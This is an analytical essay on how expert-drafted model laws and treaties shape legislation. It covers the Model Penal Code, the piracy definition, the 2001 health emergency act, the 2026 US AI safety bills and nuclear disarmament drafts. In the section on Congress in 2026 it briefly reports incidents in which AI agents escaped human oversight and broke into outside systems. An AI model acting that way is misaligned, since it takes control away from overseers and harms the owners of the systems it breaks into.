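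The Model Penal Code neither endorsed nor condemned the death penalty, so it put a section restricting the penalty's use in brackets. Still, several states later based their death penalty statutes on that section, and the Supreme Court drew on it in deciding which death penalty laws the Constitution allows.

Expert backing did not always get a code enacted. Draft codes failed in California, Massachusetts, Michigan and several other states. A national commission wrote a complete federal code in 1971, and one later version passed the Senate but not the House of Representatives.

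### How judges use the text and the commentary

Thousands of court opinions cite the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code. Some come from states that never wrote a modern criminal code, where judges use the Institute's text to settle questions that the statutes leave open. The text can then affect the outcome of a trial even though no legislator voted for it.

The commentary also gives the lawyers who wrote it influence over the law after a legislature enacts it. American judges must follow the legislature's intention when they interpret an unclear statute, but many state legislatures keep few records of their debates. If a provision came from the code, the Institute's commentary is often the best available explanation of its purpose. An outside group that publishes only the articles of its model gives up this influence.

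The final commentaries came out in 1980 and 1985, after nearly all the states that revised their codes had done so. A court can fairly assume that a state's drafters had seen the reasoning where those volumes repeat the comments on the drafts of the 1950s. But where the Institute revised the comments, a judge may be reading an explanation that nobody in that state's legislature could have known.

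The commentary also makes a code easier to study. The later volumes describe how the states had treated each provision, so a legislator could learn which articles other states had rejected.

### Why nearly every state adopted the Uniform Commercial Code

The Uniform Law Commission, founded in 1892, writes statutes that it hopes every state will pass in the same form. The states appoint its members, who are all lawyers and include judges, legislators and professors. This makes it closer to government than the Institute, but it can't enact laws.

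A study committee first considers whether a subject needs a uniform act. A drafting committee then writes one, with advisers from the American Bar Association and observers from interested groups. The full Uniform Law Commission goes through the draft line by line at two or more annual meetings. The state delegations then vote, with one vote for each state, and the act passes if a majority of the states present, and at least 20 states, approve it. Commissioners are expected to promote the act in their home states, so most states have at least one person with a reason to find a legislator to introduce it.

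The Commission's greatest success is the Uniform Commercial Code, which it wrote jointly with the American Law Institute. It covers matters such as sales of goods, cheques and secured loans. Pennsylvania passed it first, in 1953. After New York's law revision commission criticised it, the drafters made changes, and by 1968 it was law in 49 states. Louisiana has adopted most of it since 1974, but not the article on sales. The earlier Uniform Sales Act did less well. Smythe, in *Why Was the Uniform Sales Act Adopted in Some States*, counts 34 states that passed it between 1906 and 1947. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, which the Commission approved in 1999, became law in only two states, Virginia and Maryland.

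Ribstein and Kobayashi (1996), in *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws*, explain why states adopt some uniform acts more than others by weighing the benefits of uniformity against its drawbacks. A bank that handles cheques from all 50 states saves a lot of money if the same rules apply in each. A landlord with one building in Ohio gains almost nothing if Oregon has identical tenancy law. Under uniform laws, states also lose the chance to fit a law to local conditions or to try different rules and see which works best. Ribstein and Kobayashi found that states tended to adopt the acts for which the benefits of uniformity outweighed the drawbacks.

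It also found that the Commission wrote many acts where uniformity was not worthwhile, and that its influence still got some of them passed. The Commission's name therefore seems to carry some authority of its own.

*Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 1996), by the same two scholars, examines state laws on limited liability companies, which protect their owners from the firm's debts. It presents evidence that suggests states reached similar rules without a model where similarity was useful. So the Commercial Code's near-universal adoption does not only reflect its drafters' authority, because businesses would have pressed for similar laws anyway. The same reasoning may help explain why states felt free to pick and choose from the Model Penal Code. A burglary seldom crosses a state line, so Ohio loses little if its burglary law differs from Indiana's.

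### Harvard's draft treaty on piracy

In the late 1920s the League of Nations planned to write down large parts of international law, and the Harvard Research in International Law set out to prepare drafts for it. Most members were professors, but the member list in a later volume, *Draft Convention on the Law of Treaties*, includes at least three State Department officials. Harvard Law School's *Drafts of Conventions Prepared for the Codification of International Law* (1932) contains four draft treaties. The one on piracy has 19 articles, a commentary, and an accompanying collection of piracy laws from many countries. Joseph Bingham, a Stanford professor, directed the work.

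Under international law, any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas and try its crew, whatever their nationality, so the definition of piracy determines when a navy may board another country's ship. The Harvard group could not find an agreed definition to copy, because statutes, court judgments and scholars contradicted one another. Governments had also often used the word "pirate" simply to denounce their political enemies' violence at sea. *The Crime of Piracy* (2019) concludes that real codification was impossible and that the Harvard draft openly proposed what the law ought to be.

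The Harvard group's draft limited piracy to acts committed "for private ends". The phrase had already appeared in a short draft that a Japanese diplomat, Matsuda, wrote for the League in 1926. Matsuda had explained little, but the Harvard group supported the choice with research and commentary.

The League did not take up the piracy draft, but the International Law Commission drew on it in the 1950s, when it had to write rules for the high seas. In its 1956 report to the United Nations, the Commission acknowledged that the Harvard research had greatly assisted it and that in general it was "able to endorse the findings". The Commission's articles became the basis of the 1958 Convention on the High Seas. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which now governs most uses of the oceans, kept the 1958 definition of piracy with only small changes.

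| | Harvard draft, 1932 | International Law Commission, 1956 | Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | "For private ends", with no honest claim of right | "For private ends" | "For private ends" |
| Acts | Violence or depredation (plunder) with a listed intent, such as to rob or kill | Any illegal violence, detention or depredation | The same |
| Ships | If the attack starts aboard a ship, that ship or another one involved must be a pirate ship or stateless | On the high seas, people from a private ship or aircraft must attack another ship | The same, with aircraft added as targets |
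| Place | Outside every state's territory | The high seas, or a place outside every state's jurisdiction | The same |

Some wording passed from the Harvard draft to the 1982 text almost unchanged. The draft also covered "voluntary participation in the operation of a ship with knowledge of facts" that make it a pirate ship, and the 1982 text has the same clause with aircraft added. Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have arrived at that phrase independently.

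The rule that piracy requires a second ship comes only partly from the Harvard draft of 1932. *Defining Piracy Under International Law*, which prints the definitions of 1932, 1958 and 1982, traces this requirement to 1932. But under the Harvard wording, a single ship was enough if it was a pirate ship or stateless. The International Law Commission made the condition stricter and explained that an attack by a ship's own crew or passengers on that ship is not piracy. It noted that most writers agreed, so the rule might well have entered the 1958 treaty without the Harvard draft.

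In 1982 few governments wanted to argue about the piracy articles. *Defining Piracy Under International Law* quotes a scholar who thought that negotiators kept them almost verbatim "apparently to avoid re-opening old controversies." The negotiators rejected a proposal to include failed attempts, and another by Peru to delete the phrase about places outside any state's jurisdiction. Because they were working from the earlier text, its wording stayed unless someone had a strong enough reason to change it, and nobody did.

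### Hijackers, whalers and failed attacks

Three years after the High Seas Convention, opponents of Portugal's government boarded the liner *Santa Maria* as passengers and seized it. Governments handled the case through diplomacy, and some discussed whether rebels at sea fell under an exception. In 1985 members of a Palestinian group hijacked an Italian cruise ship, the *Achille Lauro*, off Egypt and killed an American passenger. President Reagan expected the hijackers to be tried for piracy. But they had boarded as passengers rather than attacking from a second ship, and their aims were arguably political.

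Governments responded with the 1988 convention on the safety of navigation, another treaty, which makes it a crime to seize a ship by force, whether or not another ship is involved. It is weaker than piracy law in one respect, because it binds only the states that join it. Those states must prosecute or extradite a suspect, but the treaty does not create the general right to act that every state has against pirates.

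The words "private ends" in the definition of piracy may exclude anyone with a political motive, or only people acting with a state's authority. In 2013 a US appeals court took the second view in a case about activists who had used violence against Japanese whaling ships. Opinio Juris' *Judge Kozinski's "Rich History" of Piracy* (2013) criticised the court's account of how lawyers had traditionally understood the phrase. Another law blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, supported the court and cited the Harvard commentary on the article that defines piracy, where it found no test of motive. Heller (2013), in *Why Political Ends are Public Ends, Not Private Ends*, disagreed and cited the same commentary's notes on a later article. Both sides treated explanations that a group of professors had published 81 years earlier as the best evidence of the law, but those explanations did not settle the matter.

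The phrase "private ends" has probably done less practical damage than the amount of argument about it suggests. According to *The Crime of Piracy*, national courts consistently refused to accept a political motive as an excuse in the few criminal cases that raised the question. The second-ship rule has left a clearer gap, because "against another ship" cannot be read to cover a hijacking by people already on board.

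The definition is also unclear about whether a failed attack counts as piracy. In 2010 an American judge dismissed a piracy charge, ruling that piracy meant robbery at sea, which left out attackers who never got aboard. An appeals court rejected that reading in 2012. The United States has not joined the 1982 treaty, but American judges have treated its definition as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined.

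During the wave of Somali piracy from 2008 to 2013, the UN Security Council repeatedly affirmed that the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea set out the law on piracy. Mauritius, Seychelles and Somalia wrote the convention's definition of piracy into their own statutes. A protocol that would give an African court power over international crimes also copies the definition, adding only the word "boat".

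Experts who now review the definition of piracy tend to find it inadequate but leave it unchanged. A working group of the Institute of International Law (2023), a long-established private association of international lawyers, suspected the definition was too narrow but agreed not to suggest amending it, and the Institute resolved that the 1982 provisions reflect customary law. In the same year, the International Law Commission provisionally adopted a definition for new articles on piracy and armed robbery at sea. Teillet (2023) complained that the Commission had missed its chance to reform the law.

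*Prevention and Repression of Piracy and Armed Robbery at Sea* (Fife, 2026), a statement by the chair of the Commission's drafting committee, includes the text as of July 2026. The definition of piracy still contains "for private ends" and "against another ship". The committee has dealt with some problems by adding articles around the definition. One covers ships steered by artificial intelligence or by remote control, and another requires states to make attempted piracy a crime.

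Governments are understandably cautious about reopening the definition of piracy. Every navy's right to arrest pirates rests on it, and a new negotiation might produce a narrower definition or no agreement at all. But as a result, a choice made in 1932, for a treaty that never existed, has lasted 94 years without a full debate among governments about whether it was right.

### Politics and capture

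Critics object that expert codes present political choices as technical ones. The Model Penal Code rests on the view that punishment exists to deter crime and to treat or confine dangerous people. Wechsler rejected the rival view that punishment should give offenders what they deserve, and that view's best-known American defender, Jerome Hall, took no meaningful part in the drafting. A legislator who adopted the code's rule on attempts took a side in that dispute, perhaps without knowing it.

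The drafters argue in their defence that they published their reasons and that legislatures were free to refuse. This is largely convincing for criminal law, because states did refuse the provisions that depended most on the theory. Robinson, in *Can a Model Penal Code Second Save the States from Themselves?*, acknowledges serious flaws in the code but thinks that forty years of piecemeal amendments by state legislatures have harmed criminal law more.

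The defence is weaker for piracy. The Harvard group said openly that it was proposing new law, but each later body relied on the one before it, and courts and the Security Council eventually cited the result as settled custom. A judge reading the 1982 convention would have to trace the rule back through three earlier documents to learn that it began as a proposal.

The second objection is that interested parties can capture the drafting. Kobayashi and Ribstein (2011), in *Law as a Byproduct*, point out that nobody can own a text once it becomes law, so private drafters cannot earn much by selling it. These drafters write laws as a sideline to other work and have mixed motives. A professor may want a reputation, and a practising lawyer may have clients who would benefit from the law.

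The fight over software contracts is the best test of how well the safeguards work. The Uniform Law Commission and the American Law Institute spent several years on a new article of the Commercial Code to cover them. *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales* (Kobayashi and Ribstein, 1999) records that academics, consumer groups and parts of industry strongly criticised the drafts from the beginning. The Institute then withdrew, and the Commission issued the text alone as the act that only Virginia and Maryland passed. Critics thought it favoured software companies, and some other states passed laws to shield their residents from it.

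The safeguards worked in that case because a second expert body could withdraw and the legislatures noticed when it did. But they depend on somebody paying attention. Software contracts had attracted organised opponents on several sides, while a uniform act on a dull subject may attract none. The finding that the Commission's influence got some unneeded acts through state legislatures suggests that lawmakers do not always check what experts send them.

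## What a ready draft does when a crisis comes

The Model Penal Code's drafters could take eleven years because no legislature was waiting for them. After a terrorist attack or a banking collapse, legislators may want a law within weeks, and they tend to use whatever text somebody has already written. The best-known account of such moments is the political scientist John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on 247 interviews with officials, lobbyists and others working on American health and transport policy.

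Kingdon thought that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or an alarming statistic. Meanwhile, specialists in agencies, universities and interest groups circulate, criticise and combine proposals, sometimes for many years. Politics changes with elections, public mood and pressure from organised interests. A new problem or a political change opens a policy window, a short period in which advocates can bring all three together. They then present a measure they have long wanted as the answer.

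Proposals already in circulation have an advantage because legislators and specialists need time to get used to an idea, a process Kingdon called "softening up". A subject can reach the government's agenda without a proposal, but Kingdon thought a decision was much more likely once a problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics came together. A good draft is therefore of little use while the politics are against it.

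In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, gabsherm argues that safety advocates should prepare their proposals and contacts before an AI crisis, because policy windows are brief and unpredictable. Many are, but Kingdon found that some open on schedule, such as when a programme comes up for renewal.

### The health emergency act of 2001

In early October 2001, soon after the attacks of 11 September, doctors in Florida diagnosed a patient with inhalation anthrax. Letters containing the spores killed five people in the United States that autumn. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked the Center for Law and the Public's Health, run jointly by Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities, for a model law on health emergencies that states could pass. The center published the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act on 23 October, less than three weeks after the Florida diagnosis,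 and a revised version on 21 December, in time for the legislative sessions that most states begin in January.

The academics could work this fast because they had already done much of the thinking. Lawrence Gostin, the Georgetown law professor who led the drafting, had published a long study of state infectious disease law with two colleagues in 1999. They found much of that law outdated, with different rules for different diseases. Since 2000, a foundation-funded project called Turning Point, in which Gostin's centre took part, had also been preparing a general model law on public health, though it did not publish the text until 2003. Some clauses of the emergency act also adapted existing state statutes.

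Under the act, a governor could declare a public health emergency if an attack or a new infectious agent was likely to kill or disable large numbers of people. Health officials could then take over hospitals and supplies, paying compensation, and require people to be tested, vaccinated or treated. They could quarantine people without a court order if waiting for one would be dangerous, but then had to ask a court for approval within ten days.

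George Annas, a health law professor at Boston University, made the best-known case against the act in *Bioterrorism, Public Health, and Civil Liberties* (2002). Annas thought a bioterrorist attack would mainly be a federal matter, and he found it unclear why states needed sweeping new powers. The act let a state require doctors to help in order to keep their licences, and it shielded officials from most lawsuits. Annas argued that people had cooperated willingly in 2001, and that officials who relied on force would lose the public trust that makes people come forward.

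By the time the article appeared, the drafters had already given way on several points. The October version made refusing vaccination a crime and barred the legislature from ending an emergency for the first 60 days, after which ending it required a two-thirds vote. In the December version, the legislature could end an emergency at any time by a simple majority. People could decline vaccination for reasons of health, religion or conscience, although officials could quarantine them if they did. The drafters also labelled the text a draft for discussion and said it did not represent the views of the CDC or of the associations of governors, legislators and health officials that had advised them. An outside group can publish a rough text early and correct it in public, which is much harder for a legislature to do once it has passed a law.

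By July 2006, according to the drafters' centre, legislators had introduced parts of the text in 171 bills or resolutions in 44 states, the District of Columbia and the Northern Mariana Islands, and 38 states and the District had passed 66 of them. The count is generous because it includes any measure with provisions taken from the act or "closely related" to it, and states often changed what they took. Under Minnesota's version, for example, people have a fundamental right to refuse treatment, testing and vaccination even in an emergency, though officials may still isolate them. As with the Model Penal Code, states adopted the act's structure more readily than provisions that voters might fear.

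Some governors used laws based on the act during COVID-19, the kind of emergency its drafters had written for. Maryland's governor, Larry Hogan, relied partly on a 2002 statute on "catastrophic health emergencies". New Mexico's Supreme Court upheld fines of up to $5,000 a day under that state's 2003 law and later ruled that the state did not owe compensation to the businesses it had restricted. But Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, closed businesses under a 1945 law until the state's highest court struck it down in October 2020. Every governor had declared some kind of emergency by mid-March 2020, whether or not their state had a statute based on the act. The model presumably gave some states clearer legal grounds for their orders, but it is hard to show that it made them act sooner or better.

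The pandemic also turned many legislators against such powers. Weber and Barry-Jester (2021), in *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic*, counted at least 26 states that had passed laws permanently weakening officials' authority. ALEC offered its own model for limiting emergency powers. In 2023, after about two years of drafting, the Uniform Law Commission approved a new model act on governors' authority in health emergencies.

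The academics were an outside group, but a federal agency had asked for their draft, so the act is weaker evidence of what a campaign group could do with an unsolicited text.

### Drafts that officials had prepared

Advocates of preparation often cite three other American cases, in which the drafts came from inside government.

The first example is the bank rescue of 2008. In April of that year, two Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a memo of about ten pages called "Break the Glass", which set out a plan to buy $500 billion of mortgage assets from banks, along with the alternatives. In a three-page bill dated 20 September, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the Treasury asked for $700 billion. The bill would have stopped courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. gabsherm writes that the rescue's terms came largely from a three-page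 proposal that the Treasury had drafted months before the crisis, but the documents show that the memo and the bill were separate texts.

Congress kept the $700 billion but released it in stages, allowed court review, and added oversight bodies and limits on executive pay. The House still rejected the bill on 29 September, and a longer version became law on 3 October. Within two weeks the Treasury had decided to put the first $250 billion into bank shares instead of mortgage assets. Kashkari and Swagel had listed buying shares as an alternative. The planning seems to have helped most by letting officials change course quickly, since they had already considered other uses for the money.

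The second case is the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers after the 2001 attacks. The Justice Department sent Congress a draft on 19 September, and President George W. Bush signed the law on 26 October. The department could move quickly because it had wanted some of these powers for years. In 2000, for example, the Clinton administration had proposed extending telephone-tracing orders to cover the internet. Congress still set many of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. It also limited the detention of foreign suspects without charge to seven days, though the department had asked for indefinite detention.

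The third case is the weakest example of a crisis creating a sudden opening for a ready draft. Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in 2018 to propose a national strategy on cyberattacks. The commission published more than 80 recommendations in March 2020, followed by legislative text. In December 2020 the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian spies had entered many government networks through a software supplier. But both houses of Congress had passed about 25 of the recommendations days earlier, as part of the regular annual defence bill. The hack did help bring about a law requiring companies to report serious cyberattacks, but that took another 15 months.

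Four of the commission's 14 members were sitting members of Congress who could put its text into bills themselves. gabsherm also says about 80 per cent of the recommendations were in force within five years, though that figure appears to include some that officials had nearly but not fully carried out.

gabsherm acknowledges that the legislation in all three cases came from relationships inside government. They are good evidence that a prepared text gets used and that legislators then change its most alarming clauses. They are poor evidence that an outside group could have supplied it. Treasury and Justice Department officials did not have to persuade anyone to introduce their drafts, because the president was already asking Congress for a law.

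### Congress in September 2026

Washington had several AI safety texts in the summer of 2026. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), introduced by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would have the government test advanced models and use the results to guide later regulation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte followed it on 23 July with a full bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan cosponsored. Two other House members had a bill to require a "kill switch" in powerful models.

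The alarm grew during a summer of incidents in which AI agents escaped human oversight and broke into outside systems. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that a researcher resigned from Anthropic in early September and warned that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. Solender (2026) found in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the warnings had revived the existing bills. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on theirs, and the sponsors of the others promoted them again. Kingdon would have predicted much the same, at least about attention.

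Gold's sources thought only one text could pass before 2027, and it was not yet public. Three senators were negotiating it: Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. They were building on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Because the base text was the senators' own, AI companies and advocacy groups could only try to amend it, and they were sending comments on the draft to Senate staff.

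*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

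### Why the talks stalled

The three senators had been close to an agreement in the summer, before the alarm peaked. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to …*, which relays reporting by the news outlet Punchbowl, attributes the delay to disagreements with Anthropic. The company wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions. Cruz also cancelled a markup, the committee session at which senators amend and vote on a bill, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

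By September the disagreements had widened. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was outside the talks and wanted independent testing and strong federal standards. She opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected further difficulty.

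The Republican leadership was the larger obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump had called the issue a "hoax" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson thought AI companies could regulate themselves. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect a vote on any solution. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and the House was about to leave for six weeks, until after the November elections.

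On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They asked that the government, not the companies, set binding safety standards, that independent evaluators test models before public release and before internal use, and that states remain free to pass stronger laws. These were minimum conditions for a law, and the letter offered no wording for them. That was probably sensible, since the senators already had a text and a coalition this broad might not have agreed on the wording.

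On the same day, Trahan and another Democrat, Don Beyer, urged the House leadership to act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). But *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) already described the window before the elections as "essentially shut". John Kennedy, a Republican senator, planned to ask the Senate to pass a kill-switch bill without a vote. The bill would let the companies control the switch, and Kennedy thought nothing broader was possible. By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement and any markup would have to wait until after the elections.

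Nothing in this sequence suggests that Congress lacked a text. Roll Call judged in mid-September that no bill had a critical mass of support. In 2001 and 2008 the president wanted a law and sent Congress a draft, so the argument was about its terms. In 2026 the president denied that the problem existed. The health emergency act was also easier to pass because one state could adopt it while its neighbour refused, whereas an AI bill needed a majority in both houses of Congress at the same time.

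Legislators also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws. In 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws. Better drafting could not settle this disagreement, because every version of the clause would require someone to give up something they care about.

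Drafting may have mattered more over the summer, when the senators were reportedly near a deal and the open questions were narrower. A compromise on the Commerce Department's injunction power, worked out in advance, might have let them introduce the bill before the September alarm, though it would still have needed a president willing to sign it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework because its main requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist. Legislators can quickly copy a requirement for independent audits into a bill, but regulators can't enforce it until somebody has worked out what auditors should measure.

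### After the elections

The Democrats won control of Congress, starting in January 2027, and the proposals became stricter. On 19 November, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of a new bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with fines for violations and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text from experts and safety leaders. This was probably a better opportunity for an outside group with finished clauses than the September talks, because the legislators were asking for help and had not yet settled their base text.

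They released a full discussion draft about two weeks later. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), there were three serious bills on the most advanced models by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who backs it | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy; the only bipartisan one | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |
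| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | A licence before release |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan; Obernolte is no longer formally on it | Independent organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues considered a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. The signatories of the September letter had asked for this, but so had Cantwell, and the 99 to 1 vote had shown how unpopular a ban on state laws could be. The elections probably mattered more than any of these, since the bills' Democratic sponsors would soon need fewer Republican votes. The change had a drawback, however. Obernolte had led the original FRONTIER Act and Trahan was still talking to him, but his party still held the presidency.

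The executive branch was acting without waiting for any of these texts. A White House body called the SI Force gave frontier AI developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues said Schiff's licensing plan would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary would almost at once gain emergency powers to halt models, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the act in January 2027, those measures would not apply until the middle of 2028.

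## How much detail helps, and when a draft gets in the way

A long draft does not by itself produce a law. Congress had several long AI bills to choose from in the autumn of 2026 and had passed none of them by early December. An outside group can offer one clause, a few pages of principles, or a treaty with its own inspectors and budget, and international drafts written since 1997 cover that whole range. The longest, a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons, never became the base text of any negotiation, while governments adopted a much shorter ban on the same weapons in 2017. The nuclear powers refused the short treaty too, so this comparison doesn't show that short drafts do better.

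### The nuclear convention

In 1997 a consortium of lawyers, physicians, scientists and disarmament experts published the Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, and Costa Rica submitted it to the United Nations. The drafters revised it in 2007, and Costa Rica and Malaysia submitted the new version. It fills about 80 pages of the United Nations' *Letter dated 17 December 2007* (2008) and would abolish nuclear weapons in five phases:

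| Years after the treaty takes effect | What states must have done | Warheads Russia and the US may each keep | Warheads China, France and Britain may each keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declared weapons, material and sites; disabled the weapons; stopped production | No limit | No limit |
| 2 | Taken weapons off deployment sites and warheads off missiles | No limit | No limit |
| 5 | Destroyed or converted missiles, submarines and aircraft | 1,000 | 100 |
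| 10 | Closed or converted reactors that use highly enriched uranium | 50 | 10 |
| 15 | Destroyed every weapon | 0 | 0 |

A new agency would check all this. Any member could demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the agency's council could stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. People who knew of a violation would have to report it even if their country's secrecy laws forbade them to, and could claim asylum in any other member state if reporting put them in danger. Governments negotiating the landmine ban refused inspections on demand the same year the first version of the model came out, even though landmines are a much less important weapon.

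The drafters didn't expect governments to adopt the text unchanged. They bracketed wording they disagreed on, and they thought the model's main use was to show that nuclear disarmament was feasible. The model got a good deal of attention. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) called for negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention when it launched in April 2007. Future Policy's *Negotiations for a NWC or Package of Agreements* (2015) records that UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon called the model "a good point of departure". Costa Rica and Malaysia put it forward yet again in the United Nations' *Model Nuclear Weapons Convention* (2013), a paper for a working group on disarmament.

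The clause on when the treaty would take effect probably did more harm than the length. It required ratification by at least 65 states, including every nuclear-weapon state and every "nuclear-capable" state. The drafters seem to have had doubts, since they put the word "all" in brackets for the nuclear-weapon states. Such a clause makes sense because no country wants to destroy its weapons while a rival keeps some. But it let any nuclear-weapon or nuclear-capable state delay the treaty for all the others, except those that waived the condition for themselves. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states, and 30 years later it is still not in force.

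### Why campaigners turned to a short ban

By 2014 part of the movement wanted a different treaty. *A Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons* (2014), published by the British disarmament group Article 36, argued for a ban that willing countries could conclude on their own. The group objected to the convention mainly because it relied on the nuclear-armed states to lead negotiations in which they had shown no interest. Those states could put the convention off by describing it as the last step of a process lasting decades. Many governments that supported the convention also wanted to negotiate only in the Conference on Disarmament, which had failed for 15 years to agree on a programme of work.

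Article 36 also argued for leaving out detailed rules on how to destroy warheads and check that they were gone. Negotiators could work these out later, when a country with warheads wanted to join and would have views on the procedure. If the treaty included the rules from the start, a nuclear-armed state could cite them as an "excuse not to join".

This caused a bitter argument among campaigners. Hall's *How to Get Out of the Nuclear Swamp* describes a split mainly between younger and older campaigners. One colleague had called the convention a "fairy tale" and another a "distraction". Hall, who had fought for it since the early 1990s, noted that nuclear-armed governments dismissed it in the same words.

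A UN working group discussed options for nuclear disarmament in 2016. In a paper for the group, Ritchie (2016) listed a full convention, a ban treaty and a framework arrangement that would set general aims and leave the rest to later agreements. States that relied on nuclear weapons for protection argued for "building blocks", a series of smaller measures. According to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, the group voted 68 to 22 to recommend a conference on a ban. The General Assembly, which decides by majority, agreed.

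The conference worked from a draft by its president, not from the model convention or Article 36's outline. About 130 governments attended the first session in March 2017, and the president, Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica, compiled the draft from the views they expressed, as Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* explains. Even without the nuclear powers, delegates disagreed about detail. Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) reported during the talks that states were divided over verification and over whether to deal with existing stockpiles at all or wait for the nine countries that had them.

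Negotiators settled on two ways for a nuclear-armed country to join the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It can destroy its weapons first, or join and then destroy them under a binding plan with a deadline. The treaty left its members to set the deadline later and to choose an international authority to check the work. Governments adopted it on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. The International Peace Bureau's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* records that the Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained.

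The treaty has 20 articles and the model has 19, but the treaty takes up only about ten pages. Both texts begin their obligations with "never under any circumstances", ban the threat of use as well as use, and require states to take weapons out of service before destroying them. Both preambles recall the General Assembly's first resolution, from January 1946. These similarities are weak evidence of borrowing, since the Chemical Weapons Convention's obligations open with the same phrase and any disarmament diplomat knows the 1946 resolution. The model probably contributed more by keeping the demand for a treaty alive for 20 years.

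Article 36's outline matches the final treaty much more closely. It suggested banning the development, production, stockpiling, transfer, deployment and use of nuclear weapons, and assistance with any of these. It also suggested helping victims and cleaning up contaminated land. The treaty includes all of this, and the main omission is the group's explicit ban on financing nuclear weapons. An outside group can evidently do well by listing what a treaty should cover and letting delegates write the clauses.

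### What the thin rules cost

Critics of the ban treaty think it left out too much. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, has a basic agreement covering the nuclear material a country has to declare, and an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access to look for hidden work. Under the ban treaty, a member that never had nuclear weapons must keep the obligations it had when the treaty took effect, so a country with only the basic agreement can stay at that level. *The Nuclear Weapons Prohibition Treaty* (2020), from APLN, a network of Asian and Pacific disarmament specialists, argued that the treaty should have required every member to meet the highest standard.

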